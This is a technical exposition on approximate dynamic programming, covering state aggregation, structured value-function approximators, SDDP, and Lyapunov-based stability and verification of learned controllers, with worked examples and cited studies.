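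Even in a smaller role, the value function raised the classifier's score from 12 to 21 million lines, and the method needed about a sixth as many simulated moves as random search. The best single controller averaged 51 million lines over 10,000 games. The 2019 survey *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* still described a player built with approximate dynamic programming as the most successful.

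The choice of training positions also affected the results, which improved significantly when the sample included boards of different heights. The positions came from games played by an existing controller that clears about 31 million lines, and a new problem may not have such a controller.

### Why state aggregation does not cycle

State aggregation divides the states into cells and stores one value per cell. To evaluate a controller, it applies the Bellman update in each state, averages the results within each cell using fixed weights, and repeats until the values converge.

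Policy iteration with this kind of evaluation always stops. In every state, the greedy controller's update of the current fit is no higher than the old controller's update. Averaging preserves that order, and averaging the old controller's update returns the current fit, so the first round of evaluating the new controller cannot raise the value of any cell. Each later round starts from values no higher than those the previous round started from, so it cannot raise them either. The fits therefore never rise from one controller to the next, which rules out a cycle.

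The argument depends on using the same weights for every controller. In the two-state example, the weights follow the controller, which causes the cycle. With equal weights on both states throughout, the fit for staying is θ ≈ −0.44 instead of −8.85. That is above −1.12, so staying remains greedy and training stops at the optimal controller. With other approximators, fixed weights can make the fit itself diverge. Averages within cells cannot diverge in this way, since an average never exceeds the largest value that goes into it.

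The fitted values never rise, but the actual costs can. The price-only fit for the small battery is an example of aggregation that weights "empty" and "full" equally. Evaluating the optimal controller gives a fitted value of €300 in both cells. The next controller never charges, and training stops at fitted values of €190 and €210, the same as value iteration reached. The predictions have fallen by about a third, while the actual cost from an empty battery at the low price has risen from €292 to €380.

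Bertsekas explains that aggregation finds the exact solution to a different problem. In the battery example, that problem uses a coin toss every hour to decide whether the battery is full, regardless of what the controller did before. Charging therefore wastes money, so the optimal policy is never to charge.

Aggregation also restricts the functions the approximator can represent. With a single cell, it can represent only a constant, so the greedy controller minimises only the immediate cost. Splitting each of the 22 Tetris features into just two levels would give more than four million cells, whereas a linear approximator has 22 weights. Interpolating between grid points gives a finer approximation and keeps the convergence guarantee, because interpolation is also a form of averaging, but it cannot extrapolate a trend beyond the grid.

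### Weighting by the controller's own states

The weights within a cell affect the guarantee. Let E be the largest error of the best possible fit, with one value per cell, to the optimal value function. Van Roy, in *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration*, measures the loss multiplied by 1−γ, which turns a discounted total into an average per step. For arbitrary fixed weights,

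(1−γ) × largest loss ≤ 4γE / (1−γ),

and with equal weights some problems come arbitrarily close to this limit. If the weights are instead the long-run frequencies with which the resulting controller visits each state, then

(1−γ) × average loss ≤ 2γE,

where the average is over those same states. At γ = 0.99, the right-hand sides are 396E and 1.98E. One bound concerns the largest loss and the other an average, but the two kinds of loss become equal as γ approaches 1.

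For the battery's two price cells, E is €30, so the bounds are €1,080 and €54 per hour. The controller that never charges loses €8 per hour on Van Roy's average measure. Its battery is always empty, so weighting the fit by how often this controller visits each state puts all the weight on "empty". The fitted values become €380 and €420, exactly what the site pays. These weights correct the prediction, which matters for checking a target, but they do not improve the controller, because each cell still gives a full battery and an empty one the same value.

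Temporal-difference learning uses these weights automatically when it learns from the states its own controller visits. But the weights and the controller depend on each other, so a consistent solution may not exist. Van Roy ensures that one exists by making the controller slightly random, which adds a small term to the bound, but he leaves open whether the algorithm converges. Bertsekas notes that policy iteration is also no longer guaranteed to stop when the weights change, and considers it unclear which choice is better in practice.

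### Bounds for binned Q-learning

Q-learning can also use cells, storing one entry for each cell-action pair. If a fixed controller gathers the data, the weights stay fixed, so training doesn't cycle. *Quantizer Design for Finite Model Approximations, Model Learning, and Quantized Q-Learning* (Biçer, Kara and Yüksel, 2025) builds on an earlier result that the entries converge to the optimal values of a simplified model. In that model, each cell's costs and transition probabilities are averages over the states that the training controller visits in that cell.

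Their bound on the value error from a given starting state has the form

|V̂ − V*| ≤ K / (1−γ) × average distance between states in the same cell.

The average measures how far the states on a controller's path are from the states that training visited in the same cell, and it is taken for the controller that makes this distance largest. K is larger when costs and transition probabilities change more sharply between nearby states. The probabilities must change gradually, which excludes most systems whose next state is determined by the current state and action.

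The bound covers unbounded state spaces, where one cell has to take in everything beyond the grid, provided the system tends to drift back from extreme states. With M cells and n state variables, it shrinks in proportion to

M^(−(1−1/m)/n),

where m is larger when the drift condition controls extreme states more strongly. Even for very large m, halving the bound in ten dimensions takes about a thousand times as many cells. With m = 2, it takes about a million times as many.

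These theorems bound the value error but not the cost of the resulting controller. The bound also loosens as the starting state moves away from the origin, so it does not give the single worst-case error that the greedy bound requires. Biçer and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the controllers do approach the optimum as the cells become finer.

Using small cells only where they improve performance can reduce the number required. *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026) uses the Bellman error to derive a computable bound on the loss from a given set of cells. Its algorithm splits or merges cells during training to reduce the estimated loss.

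## Using the known shape of the optimal value function

In Jones and Peet's problem, the true value function V* always increases with position, so it cannot have the dip that trapped their controller. Designers can often derive such properties of V* from theory before collecting data. They can then build the right shape into the approximator, enforce it during training or check for it afterwards.

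### Where the shape comes from

Most proofs of the shape of V* work backwards in time. They show that if the future cost has a certain shape, one Bellman update preserves it. When value iteration starts from zero, every iterate then has this shape, and the limit V* usually does too.

The simplest case is a linear system with quadratic costs. Suppose the state moves from x to ax + bu, and each step costs qx² + ru². If the future cost is px², the best action is u = −kx with k = γpab/(r + γpb²). Substituting it gives another quadratic, with

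p_new = q + γa²pr / (r + γpb²).

With a, b, q and r all equal to 1 and γ = 0.9, p converges to about 1.59. Random disturbances with zero mean only add a constant to the value function. The argument no longer holds if u is limited, because the best action is then no longer proportional to the state.

Such a limit does not break convexity, which means that a straight line between two points on the graph never runs below the graph. *Numerical Methods for Convex Multistage Stochastic Optimization* (2023) gives the usual conditions. The next state must be a linear function of the state and action plus a constant, the cost must be convex in both together, the allowed pairs of state and action must form a convex set, and decisions must not affect the random influences. These conditions are enough because they allow the best plans from two stock levels to be averaged. The average plan is allowed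 from the level halfway between them and costs at most the average of the two costs, and the best plan from that level costs no more than the average plan.

Many storage and inventory problems meet these conditions. In the classic inventory problem, a shop pays for each unit it orders, holds or owes to customers. If demand is independent from one period to the next, convexity also implies that the optimal controller orders up to a certain level y*, or orders nothing if stock is already above it. For energy storage with random prices, the optimal value function is convex in the stored energy at each price, but generally not in energy and price together, because the bill is price times quantity.

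Monotonicity needs weaker conditions. Jiang and Powell (2014), in *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Monotone Value Functions*, consider problems in which having more of something is never a disadvantage. In terms of costs, starting with more must lead to at least as much at the next step and to no higher an immediate cost, for every action and every random outcome. The random influences must also be independent of the amount held. A controller in the better state can then take the best action for the worse state at no greater cost. Their examples include energy storage without holding costs, machine replacement (a healthier machine has a lower future cost), and batch service (the value function is monotone in the number of waiting customers).

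These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In Jiang and Powell's replacement problem, the owner must replace a failed part at once, so failure leads to a better next state than wear does. V* is still monotone because the owner can also replace a worn part, at no more than the cost of replacing a failed one.

When a controller cannot observe the state, it can act on its belief, a list of probabilities for the possible states. Suppose a machine is broken with probability b, a repair costs €10 and leaving a broken machine alone costs €40. With one step left, the lowest expected cost is the smaller of 10 and 40b, two straight lines that cross at b = 0.25. With more steps left, a plan consists of an action and a further plan for each possible observation. Any plan's expected cost is linear in the belief, and V* is the minimum of finitely many such functions, so it is piecewise linear and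 concave. With rewards instead of costs, V* is a maximum and therefore convex.

The number of pieces can grow very quickly. The formula in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* gives 27 two-step plans, 2,187 three-step plans and more than 14 million four-step plans for a problem with three actions and two possible observations. Many of these plans are never the best, but finding all the useful ones is intractable. With an infinite horizon, V* may not be piecewise linear.

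The kink at b = 0.25 is where the best action switches from leaving the machine alone to repairing it. V* is the minimum of the actions' costs, so its slope usually jumps where two of those costs cross. In Jones and Peet's example, the best control switches at x = 0, and at the start of the run the slope of V* drops there from about 2.72 to 0.37. In convex storage problems, kinks also occur where a limit such as reservoir capacity begins to bind, and there the slope rises instead.

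### Features and networks that match the shape

For the linear system with quadratic costs, x² and a constant are the only features needed to represent the optimal value function. The same features can fit poorly in other problems. Suppose stocking up today is free and a shop's customers will want exactly ten units tomorrow, with each leftover unit costing €1 and each missing unit €9. The future cost of holding y units is then a lopsided V with its lowest point at 10, which y² and a constant cannot reproduce.

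A quadratic fitted by least squares, with equal weight on all stock levels from 0 to 20, has its minimum at about 14.3. The greedy controller therefore overstocks, at a cost of about €4.30 instead of zero. The quadratic is convex, as theory requires, but it cannot match the sharp bend in the V-shaped optimal value function, so fitting the steep side shifts its minimum towards the shallow side. The hinge features max(10 − y, 0) and max(y − 10, 0) can represent that function exactly.

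If the designer does not know where the kink is, a weighted sum of hinge functions placed at different stock levels will approximate the value function closely. The sum is convex whatever the data, as long as the weights are non-negative. Uncertain demand makes the value function easier to approximate, because averaging over many possible kinks smooths the function.

Neural networks can also be made convex by construction. An input-convex network passes the state to every layer with weights of either sign, but the weights between layers must be non-negative and the activation functions must be convex and non-decreasing, such as max(0, z). Each layer then adds up convex functions and applies a non-decreasing convex function to the sum, so the output is convex in the state.

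Monotone networks use non-negative weights along every path from the chosen input to the output, with increasing activation functions. If all the activations are max(0, z), such a network can represent only convex functions, so it could not represent V* in Jones and Peet's example, which increases with x but becomes less steep at zero. Other activations, or a final step that takes the minimum over several groups of units, remove this restriction. With or without it, these networks guarantee only the shape, and training can still converge to the wrong function of that shape.

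### Projecting each update onto monotone functions

Jiang and Powell enforce monotonicity during training. Their method stores one value per state. After each new observation, it updates the visited state's value and then corrects any other values that violate monotonicity with respect to it. When the values are costs, the method lowers the estimate for every better state whose estimate is above the visited state's, and raises the estimate for every worse state whose estimate is below it.

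For example, a battery might have five charge levels, 0 to 4, each with an initial estimate of €300. An observation lowers the estimate at level 2 to €280, so the method also lowers levels 3 and 4 to €280. If the next update sets level 3 to €290, the estimate at level 2 is below the one at level 3, so the method raises it to €290. The estimates are now €300, €300, €290, €290 and €280.

Jiang and Powell prove that this is the smallest change, in the least-squares sense, that makes the function monotone while keeping the new value. An ordinary projection would change the new value too. After the first observation, it would average the €280 with the two €300 estimates at higher levels, setting all three to €293. In a large table, where almost every entry still has its initial value, such averaging would undo nearly all progress.

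The estimates converge to V* if training visits every state infinitely often, the step sizes shrink suitably and the observations are bounded and correct on average. Plain table-based value iteration has much the same guarantee, so the projection mainly saves time. Jiang and Powell measured the time saved on problems small enough to solve exactly. The last two columns give the time their method needed to reach 90% of the optimal reward.

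| Problem | States per time step | Time for exact solution | Time to reach 90% | Share of exact time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement, three variables | 1,331 | 49 seconds | 3 seconds | 5.3% |
| Machine replacement, seven variables | 19.5 million | 7.2 days | 23 hours | 13.1% |
| Energy storage, smaller device | 71,176 | 11.6 hours | 13 minutes | 1.9% |
| Energy storage, larger device | 117,096 | 32 hours | 14 minutes | 0.7% |
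| Diabetes treatment, with treatment cost | 1.3 million | 56 hours | 40 minutes | 1.2% |

On the replacement problems, Q-learning and the same algorithm without the projection both barely improved. Two methods that generalise across states without using monotonicity, kernel regression and policy iteration with quadratic polynomials, ended roughly 10 to 15 percentage points behind.

The diabetes problem shows why spreading information across states matters. When treatment was free, every method reached between 75% and 90% of the optimum. With a small treatment cost, the algorithm without the projection stayed below 10%. It updated one state at a time from a flat initial function, so the predicted benefit of treatment stayed too small to justify the cost. Jiang and Powell chose the parameters to make the problem interesting rather than medically realistic, and they gave their algorithms the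 transition probabilities.

The theorem applies only to value functions stored as tables. For a value function that is a weighted sum of features, Jiang and Powell give a similar projection but note that it generally has no simple solution.

### Building a convex function from tangent planes

A tangent plane to a convex function never rises above it. Stochastic dual dynamic programming (SDDP), which Pereira and Pinto introduced in 1991, uses this fact to approximate V* from below. It keeps a collection of planes, called cuts, for each stage of the problem, and its estimate at any point is the height of the highest cut there. In the standard version, every stage is a linear program. Each iteration has two passes:

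1. The forward pass simulates the current greedy controller on randomly drawn outcomes and records the states it visits.
2. The backward pass starts at the last stage. At each recorded state, it solves the stage's linear program for every possible outcome. The dual solution, a by-product of solving the program, shows how much the cost would change if the state changed slightly. Averaging the costs and slopes over the outcomes gives a new cut for the stage before.

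Every cut lies at or below V*. The backward pass uses an estimate of later costs that is never too high, so the cost it computes is never too high, and neither is any tangent plane to it. The approximate value at the starting state is therefore a lower bound on the optimal cost, which helps estimate how far a controller is from the optimum.

The small battery example shows how the cuts develop if the battery can hold any fraction x of a unit. If all costs after the next hour count as zero, that hour costs 20(1 − x) or 60(1 − x), depending on the price, so the first cut is their average, 40 − 40x. Repeating the update gives 68 − 40x, then about 93 − 40x, and the cuts converge to the true function, 320 − 40x.

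The slope is right from the start, as it is after a single sweep of value iteration, so one cut is enough for the optimal controller, even though the height takes much longer to converge.

In general, the number of cuts needed for a given accuracy everywhere grows exponentially with the number of state variables. SDDP avoids some of this work by placing cuts only where its own controller goes. Leclère (2026), in *SDDP has polynomial iteration complexity in the horizon*, bounds the number of iterations this takes. A bad iteration is one in which the controller's expected cost exceeds the lower bound by more than ε per stage. With T stages and d state variables, the expected number of bad iterations is at most proportional to

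T / ε^(d+1).

Earlier bounds for randomly sampled forward passes grew exponentially with T. The new bound grows linearly, provided that the slopes of the cuts and the range of costs per stage do not grow with T. It still depends heavily on the number of state variables, since halving ε multiplies the bound by 4 with one state variable and by 2,048 with ten.

In Leclère's proof, when calculations are exact, the gap between the controller's expected cost and the lower bound equals the expected sum of the Bellman errors along the controller's path. A large gap therefore means large errors at visited states, which new cuts correct. Because the cuts have bounded slopes, each correction also raises the estimate at nearby states. The estimate cannot rise above V*, so the number of large corrections is limited.

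The theorem does not show which iterations are good, because the algorithm does not compute the gap. *Numerical Methods for Convex Multistage Stochastic Optimization* describes two ways to decide when to stop. One is to compare the lower bound with the controller's average cost in simulation, but on larger problems the difference may not become small enough in reasonable time. The other, more practical way is to stop when the lower bound levels off, but this tests only convergence.

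### When the sign of the slope is enough

In Jones and Peet's example, where the state moves with velocity xu and only its final position matters, the greedy controller needs only the sign of the slope. With u between −1 and 1, it solves

min over u of V̂ₓ(t, x) · x · u,

where V̂ₓ is the slope of V̂ with respect to x. Suppose this slope is positive everywhere.

- If x is positive, the factor multiplying u is positive, so the controller chooses u = −1. The state shrinks towards zero as fast as possible.
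- If x is negative, the factor is negative, so the controller chooses u = 1. This drives the state further below zero, which lowers the final cost.
- If x is zero, the state cannot move, and every action is equally good.

The controller therefore takes an optimal action in every state. The size of the slope does not matter, so the function 1000x + 5,000,000 gives an optimal controller despite its large value error. The trapping dip cannot occur, because it requires a stretch where V̂ falls as x rises.

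The slope must be strictly positive, because all actions tie where it is zero and the controller may stop there. Even a strictly increasing function can fail this condition. For example, (x − 0.75)³ has zero slope at x = 0.75, and a controller that breaks the tie by choosing u = 0 can get stuck there.

The argument also depends on control having no cost. If control costs 0.1|u| per unit of time, then for positive x the greedy controller acts only where V̂ₓ · x exceeds 0.1. With V̂ = 0.05x, it keeps u = 0 from x = 1 and incurs a total cost of 1, whereas u = −1 throughout would cost about 0.47.

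### Shape as a test

A function fitted to V* that violates a proven property must be wrong somewhere, and the size of the violation shows by at least how much. Suppose V̂ predicts that a full battery costs Δ more than an empty one, while theory shows that it cannot cost more. The errors at the two states then differ by at least Δ, so

largest value error ≥ Δ/2.

The same bound holds when V* is convex and V̂ at the midpoint between two points exceeds the average of its values at those points by Δ. Neither check requires computing V* or collecting new data.

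Small violations can still do serious harm. The narrowest of Jones and Peet's dips traps the controller, even though it implies a value error of only about 0.00007. That dip is two millionths wide, so a test at 1,000 random points between 0 and 1 would find it in only about one of every 500 runs. If the value function is stored as a table, one can check every pair of neighbouring states, but for a network it is safer to build in the property than to search for violations.

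The value function of a fixed controller need not have the shape of V*. A controller that replaces good machines and leaves worn ones alone can have a higher cost when it starts with a good machine. Forcing its fitted value function to be monotone would hide this. The violation is useful evidence against the controller. If its actual cost is Δ higher from the good machine than from the worn one, then

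V*(good) ≤ V*(worn) ≤ V^π(worn) = V^π(good) − Δ,

so the controller loses at least Δ when it starts with the good machine. This requires only estimates of the controller's own costs from the two states.

Passing these tests proves little, since even a constant function is both monotone and convex.

### Right shape, wrong slope or wrong model

Two of the small battery's poor fits, the price-only fit and the closest one-parameter fit, have the right shape. Both are convex and never rise with stored energy when extended to partial charge by straight lines. But stored energy has no value under the price-only fit and too much under the one-parameter fit, so neither produces the optimal controller.

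The same problem arises with quadratics. In the linear example, the optimal value function is about 1.59x². If the fit is 0.1x², the controller reacts too weakly and its total cost is about 4.15x². If the state doubled at every step without control, it would still grow without limit under a controller based on the same fit.

Blurring a kink is often less serious when the kink marks a switch between two actions. The two actions have equal costs at the kink, so choosing the wrong one nearby adds little cost each time. Blurring matters more when the kink is the controller's target, as it is when the shop should stock exactly ten units.

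A proof of the value function's shape holds only for the model it assumes. Suppose the same shop can order any number of units during the day for a flat delivery fee of €20, with no charge per unit. If it starts with y units, where y is at most 10, it now pays the smaller of 9(10 − y) and 20. This function is not convex. Its tangent at nine units reaches €90 at zero stock, where the true cost is €20, so the tangent is not a lower bound. Leclère's analysis also covers cuts that don't require convexity, which slope down from the visited point at a limited rate. They stay below the true function but give little information far from that point.

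In hydropower, much can go wrong even when the value function has the right shape. *Stochastic inflows and seasonal water value at Manantali* (Affognon, Ndiaye and colleagues, 2026) applies SDDP to a reservoir in the Senegal River basin. The slopes of the cuts give the water value, which is the future cost that one more unit of stored energy would save. The operator should release water as long as the immediate saving is greater than the water value. The average water value in the study was $79.25 per megawatt-hour, within 3% of the $81.66 from a separate model.

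This agreement does not show that the controller performs well. Affognon and colleagues condensed 55 years of monthly inflows into ten scenarios, and a statistical test rejected the resulting distribution. The error was worst in dry conditions, where the tenth percentile of inflow was off by 104%. In 50 paired simulations, the SDDP controller showed no detectable advantage in cost or energy shortage over one that planned without uncertainty. The model also leaves out changes in the height of the water behind the dam. A turbine's output depends on the product of that height and the flow, and including this product could break the convexity that the cuts require.

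## Stability of the closed loop

As the fit 0.1x² showed, a value function that is too low can let the state grow without limit.

The system and its controller form a closed loop, in which the state moves from x to x⁺ = f(x, π(x)). We assume that the target is x = 0 and that the state stays there once it arrives. The target is asymptotically stable if every state that starts close enough to it stays close and converges to it. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states that converge to the target.

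A simulation tests one starting state at a time, whereas a Lyapunov function covers a whole region at once. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, define it as a continuous function V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step:

V(x⁺) < V(x) for every x other than 0.

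If such a function exists, the target is asymptotically stable.

### Value functions as Lyapunov functions

In an undiscounted problem without randomness, the Bellman equation for the optimal controller is V*(x) = c(x, π*(x)) + V*(x⁺). Rearranged, it becomes

V*(x⁺) − V*(x) = −c(x, π*(x)).

V* therefore falls at every step by exactly the cost of that step. It is a Lyapunov function if the cost is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, V* is continuous, and some controller has a finite total cost from every starting state. In *Stabilizing Value Iteration with and without Approximation Errors*, Heydari (2014) applies the same argument to the exact value function of any well-behaved stabilising controller. He notes that continuity must be proved, because the best action can change abruptly between neighbouring states.

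A fitted function V̂ has a Bellman error ε(x), so under its greedy controller

V̂(x⁺) − V̂(x) = −c(x, π(x)) − ε(x).

A positive Bellman error only makes V̂ fall faster, but a negative error larger in magnitude than the current cost makes V̂ rise. The cost approaches zero near the target, so even a tiny constant negative error can make V̂ rise there.

### An example with one state variable

Take the system x⁺ = 2x + u with cost x² + u² and no discounting, and fit V̂ = P̂x². The greedy controller minimises u² + P̂(2x + u)², which gives

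u = −2P̂x / (1 + P̂) and x⁺ = 2x / (1 + P̂).

For the optimal value function, the Bellman equation reduces to P² − 4P − 1 = 0, so the true coefficient is P = 2 + √5, or about 4.24. A controller u = −kx that multiplies the state by F at each step has an actual cost of (1 + k²)x²/(1 − F²), provided |F| < 1.

| Fitted coefficient P̂ | State multiplied by | Actual cost coefficient | Excess over the optimum |
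|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 4.92 | 16% |
| 9 | 0.20 | 4.42 | 4% |
| 4.24 (exact) | 0.38 | 4.24 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 4.33 | 2% |
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 6.78 | 60% |
| 1.1 | 0.95 | 22.6 | 433% |
| 1 | 1.00 | infinite | – |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | infinite | – |

A fit of 9 is more than twice the true value, yet its controller's cost is 4% above the optimum. A fit of 1.1 has a smaller error, but its controller costs more than five times the optimum, and fits below 1 make the loop unstable. Every function in the table is a convex quadratic with its minimum at the target, so all would pass a test of shape. Overestimates are fairly safe in this system because they can at most make the controller cancel the whole state in one step, which costs 5x². This bound does not hold for systems with limited or delayed control.

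The equation for P also has a negative solution, 2 − √5 (about −0.24). This solution has zero Bellman error in every state, yet its greedy controller multiplies the state by 2.62 at each step. The Bellman equation has only one bounded solution when costs are discounted and bounded, but neither condition holds here. A Lyapunov function must be positive, which rules out the negative solution. For the continuous-time version of such linear-quadratic problems, *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) proves that at most one solution gives a stable loop.

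### When the optimal controller is unstable

Discounting changes the rate at which V* falls. The Bellman equation now gives

V*(x⁺) − V*(x) = −c(x, π*(x)) + (1−γ)V*(x⁺),

and the last term can outweigh the cost. In the one-variable example, the optimal controller is stable only if γ is above 1/3, as Long and colleagues note. At γ = 0.3, the optimal coefficient is 2.84 and the state grows by 8% per step. The cost of each step grows by about 17%, but discounting multiplies it by 0.3, so the total stays finite. This controller has no value error and no performance loss, and it never brings the state to the target.

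de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, explain the general pattern for linear systems with quadratic costs. Discounted optimality guarantees only that the state grows more slowly than 1/√γ per step. At γ = 0.9 this allows growth of up to 5.4% per step.

In their two-variable example, the optimal controller destabilises the system when the discount factor γ is between 0.02 and 0.12, even though the system is stable without control. The loop is stable for γ below or above that range. In this class of problems, a γ close enough to 1 always gives a stable loop, but how close depends on the system.

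One can test whether V* is a Lyapunov function by checking that (1−γ)V*(x) is smaller than the current cost in every state except the target. For the one-variable system, this test is exact. In the two-variable example, it succeeds only for γ of at least 0.97, because V* can rise for a step even when the state is converging. De Brusse and colleagues derive a looser condition that succeeds for γ of at least 0.30. They also show how to construct a stabilising controller with nearly optimal cost when the optimal controller does not stabilise the system.

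Long and colleagues use a generalised Lyapunov function, which may rise for a step as long as a weighted average of its values over the next M steps is below its current value. For the one-variable system, a standard certificate that adds a quadratic term to V* proves stability only for γ above 0.809. Averaging over two steps lowers this bound to 0.623, and with longer averages it approaches the true threshold of 1/3.

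Discounting also has a benefit. According to *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026), it makes the value function smoother and less sensitive to errors in the state.

### Value iteration with approximation errors

The loss bounds for discounted problems grow without limit as γ approaches 1, so undiscounted problems need a different approach. Heydari (2014), in *Theoretical and Numerical Analysis of Approximate Dynamic Programming with Approximation Errors*, measures each fitting error against the cost in the same state. Let q(x) be the part of the cost that depends only on the state, and let eᵢ(x) be the error made when fitting round i:

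V̂ᵢ₊₁(x) = min over u of { c(x, u) + V̂ᵢ(f(x, u)) } + eᵢ(x).

His argument has three steps.

1. Suppose that |eᵢ(x)| ≤ ηq(x) in every round and every state, for some η below 1. If training starts from zero, the fits eventually lie between the optimal value functions of two altered problems, one with the state cost reduced by the share η and one with it increased by η.
2. Training stops when two successive fits differ by at most δ(x).
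3. Under the controller that is greedy for V̂ᵢ, substituting these limits gives V̂ᵢ(x⁺) − V̂ᵢ(x) ≤ δ(x) − (1−η)q(x).

V̂ᵢ therefore decreases at every step if δ(x) < (1−η)q(x) everywhere except at the target. The stopping rule can then be used in a stability proof, but only if the tolerance, like the cost, shrinks as the state approaches the target. Many implementations train a second function to imitate the greedy controller, and its errors reduce the same margin.

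The condition holds only in the region where the designer trained and checked the fit. A trajectory that starts inside this region may leave it, and the fit is then an extrapolation. Heydari therefore looks for the largest r for which the set of states with V̂(x) ≤ r lies inside the region. Since V̂ falls at every step, a trajectory that starts in this set cannot leave it, so the set is guaranteed to lie in the region of attraction.

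He tested the method on a simulated spacecraft that had to move into a circular orbit, with two position and two velocity variables.

| Training range of each variable | Highest power in the fit | Measured η | Guarantee for the chosen start |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 to 0.3 | 3 | 0.15 | None: V̂ is 4.10 there, and r is only 1.05 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 3 | 0.7 | None: the controller's fitting error exceeds its limit by 20% |
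| −0.5 to 0.5 | 5 | 0.26 | Yes: r is 4.16 |

All three controllers performed well in simulation from that start. With the first controller, the actual cost was 4.1168, the optimal cost 4.1161 and the predicted cost 4.1023. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a controller that fails them may still be stable. Heydari measured the first value of η on a grid of 20,000 states, or about 12 values per variable, and errors between grid points could be larger. He did not prove any of the values of η.

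Stopping value iteration early can also produce a controller that fails to stabilise the system. In the one-variable example, exact value iteration from zero gives the coefficients 0, 1, 3, 4 and 4.2, and the first two produce controllers that never bring the state to the target. If value iteration starts instead from the value function of a stabilising controller, the exact fits decrease towards V* and every controller along the way stabilises the system.

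Heydari (2017), in *Stability Analysis of Optimal Adaptive Control using Value Iteration with Approximation Errors*, allows for fitting errors in this version. If the initial controller's total cost is at most m times q(x), every later controller is stabilising as long as

η < 1 + 2m − √(4m² + 4m),

which is roughly 1/(4m) when m is large. For a controlled oscillator with two state variables, m was about 24 and the limit 0.010, while the measured η was 0.0021. If the controller keeps changing while it runs the system, the limit falls to about half as much, which the oscillator also met.

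These limits can be very conservative. For the one-variable system, m is 4.24 even if training starts from the optimal controller, and the limit on η is 0.053. Yet if the fit stays quadratic, errors as large as the entire state cost cannot reduce the coefficient below 3, where the controller's cost is only 2% above the optimum.

### Checking a neural network over a continuous region

Training a neural Lyapunov function usually means penalising it at sampled states where it does not decrease. A penalty of zero proves the decrease condition only at those samples. A search for violations adds any it finds to the training set, but finding none does not prove that the condition holds everywhere.

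A verifier covers every point by computing bounds over boxes of states. Take the one-variable controller with P̂ = 1.5, which multiplies the state by 0.8 at each step, and the candidate function x². For x between 1 and 2, the function is at least 1 before the step and at most 1.6² = 2.56 after it, so these bounds do not rule out an increase. Splitting the interval gives tighter bounds. For x between 1.25 and 1.5, the function is at least 1.56 before the step and at most 1.44 after it, so it must decrease. Five pieces are enough to prove that the function decreases for every x from 1 to 2.

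An interval that includes zero never passes this test, however small it is, because the lower bound on the present value is zero.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that applies this idea to neural networks. The program encloses each operation in the network between two linear functions and combines them into a linear lower bound on the whole expression. The minimum of this bound over a box is easy to compute because it is at a corner. If the minimum is positive, the box passes. Otherwise the program splits the box and tests the pieces. It handles tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor, but it may run out of time without an answer.

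The expression must also ensure that the state does not escape. For a box B, a level ρ and a small decay rate κ, the program checks that every x in B satisfies

V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(x⁺) ≤ (1−κ)V(x) and x⁺ is in B.

If V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, the states in B with V(x) < ρ then belong to the region of attraction.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, use optimisation instead. They choose networks for V that are positive away from the target by construction, some of them input-convex, so they only have to check that V decreases. The networks are piecewise linear, and a binary variable indicates which piece each unit is on. A solver computes an upper bound on the change in V within each cell, and the cell passes if this bound is negative. They exclude a small neighbourhood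 of the target, so they can prove that the state ends up near the target but not that it converges to it.

### Results by number of state variables

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) verified six two-variable systems in three to four seconds each, where the older solver dReal took between two minutes and eleven hours. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's two test systems, a pendulum and a path-following vehicle, also have two variables. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) used dReal to certify a controller that levitates an iron ball, a system with three variables, and used a linear analysis to cover the neighbourhood of the target.

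Li and colleagues' 2025 study shows how quickly verification gets harder as state variables are added in continuous time, where the decrease condition multiplies the slope of V by the velocity of the state. Verification took 21 hours for a cart balancing a pole, which has four variables. For a six-variable quadrotor restricted to a vertical plane, 58 hours of computation proved only that the state cannot leave a certain set. For a full quadrotor with twelve variables, more than a million simulated runs all converged, but a longer search often still found violations of the decrease condition.

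In discrete time, Long and colleagues fully verified a six-variable quadrotor by training the controller and the Lyapunov function together. Averaging the Lyapunov condition over three steps instead of one enlarged the certified region by 10% for the quadrotor and more than doubled it for a pendulum. For controllers already trained with standard reinforcement learning, they tested the condition only on samples. All one million states sampled for a cart-and-pole task passed, so probably fewer than about three states in a million fail. Such a test could still miss a trap as narrow as the dip in Jones and Peet's example.

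*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports results for up to eight variables, using a ring of connected units. The certified share of the test region fell from 87% with two variables to 0.85% with eight. Much of that decline is geometric, since the largest ball that fits in a cube fills 79% of it in two dimensions and 1.6% in eight. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) offers only numerical tests for a ten-variable system and describes formal verification at that size as still challenging.

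All these proofs apply to a model of the system. In one benchmark from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the model is itself a neural network trained to imitate a quadrotor.

Enforcing the decrease during operation avoids checking the whole region in advance. *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Polevoy, Capalongo and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that plans a short distance ahead and requires the learned value function to improve on average over each plan. The guarantee is statistical and covers only the planned steps. The team tested the controller on a fixed-wing aircraft that used an on-board depth camera to avoid obstacles.

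### From stability to a cost limit

In the one-variable example, x² is a Lyapunov function for the closed loop whenever P̂ > 1. Suppose the target is a total cost of at most 5x². The controllers for P̂ = 3 and P̂ = 9 meet this target, but those for P̂ = 1.5 and P̂ = 1.1 miss it even though they are stable. With P̂ = 1.1, the state takes 95 steps to shrink to 1% of its initial size, compared with five under the optimal controller.

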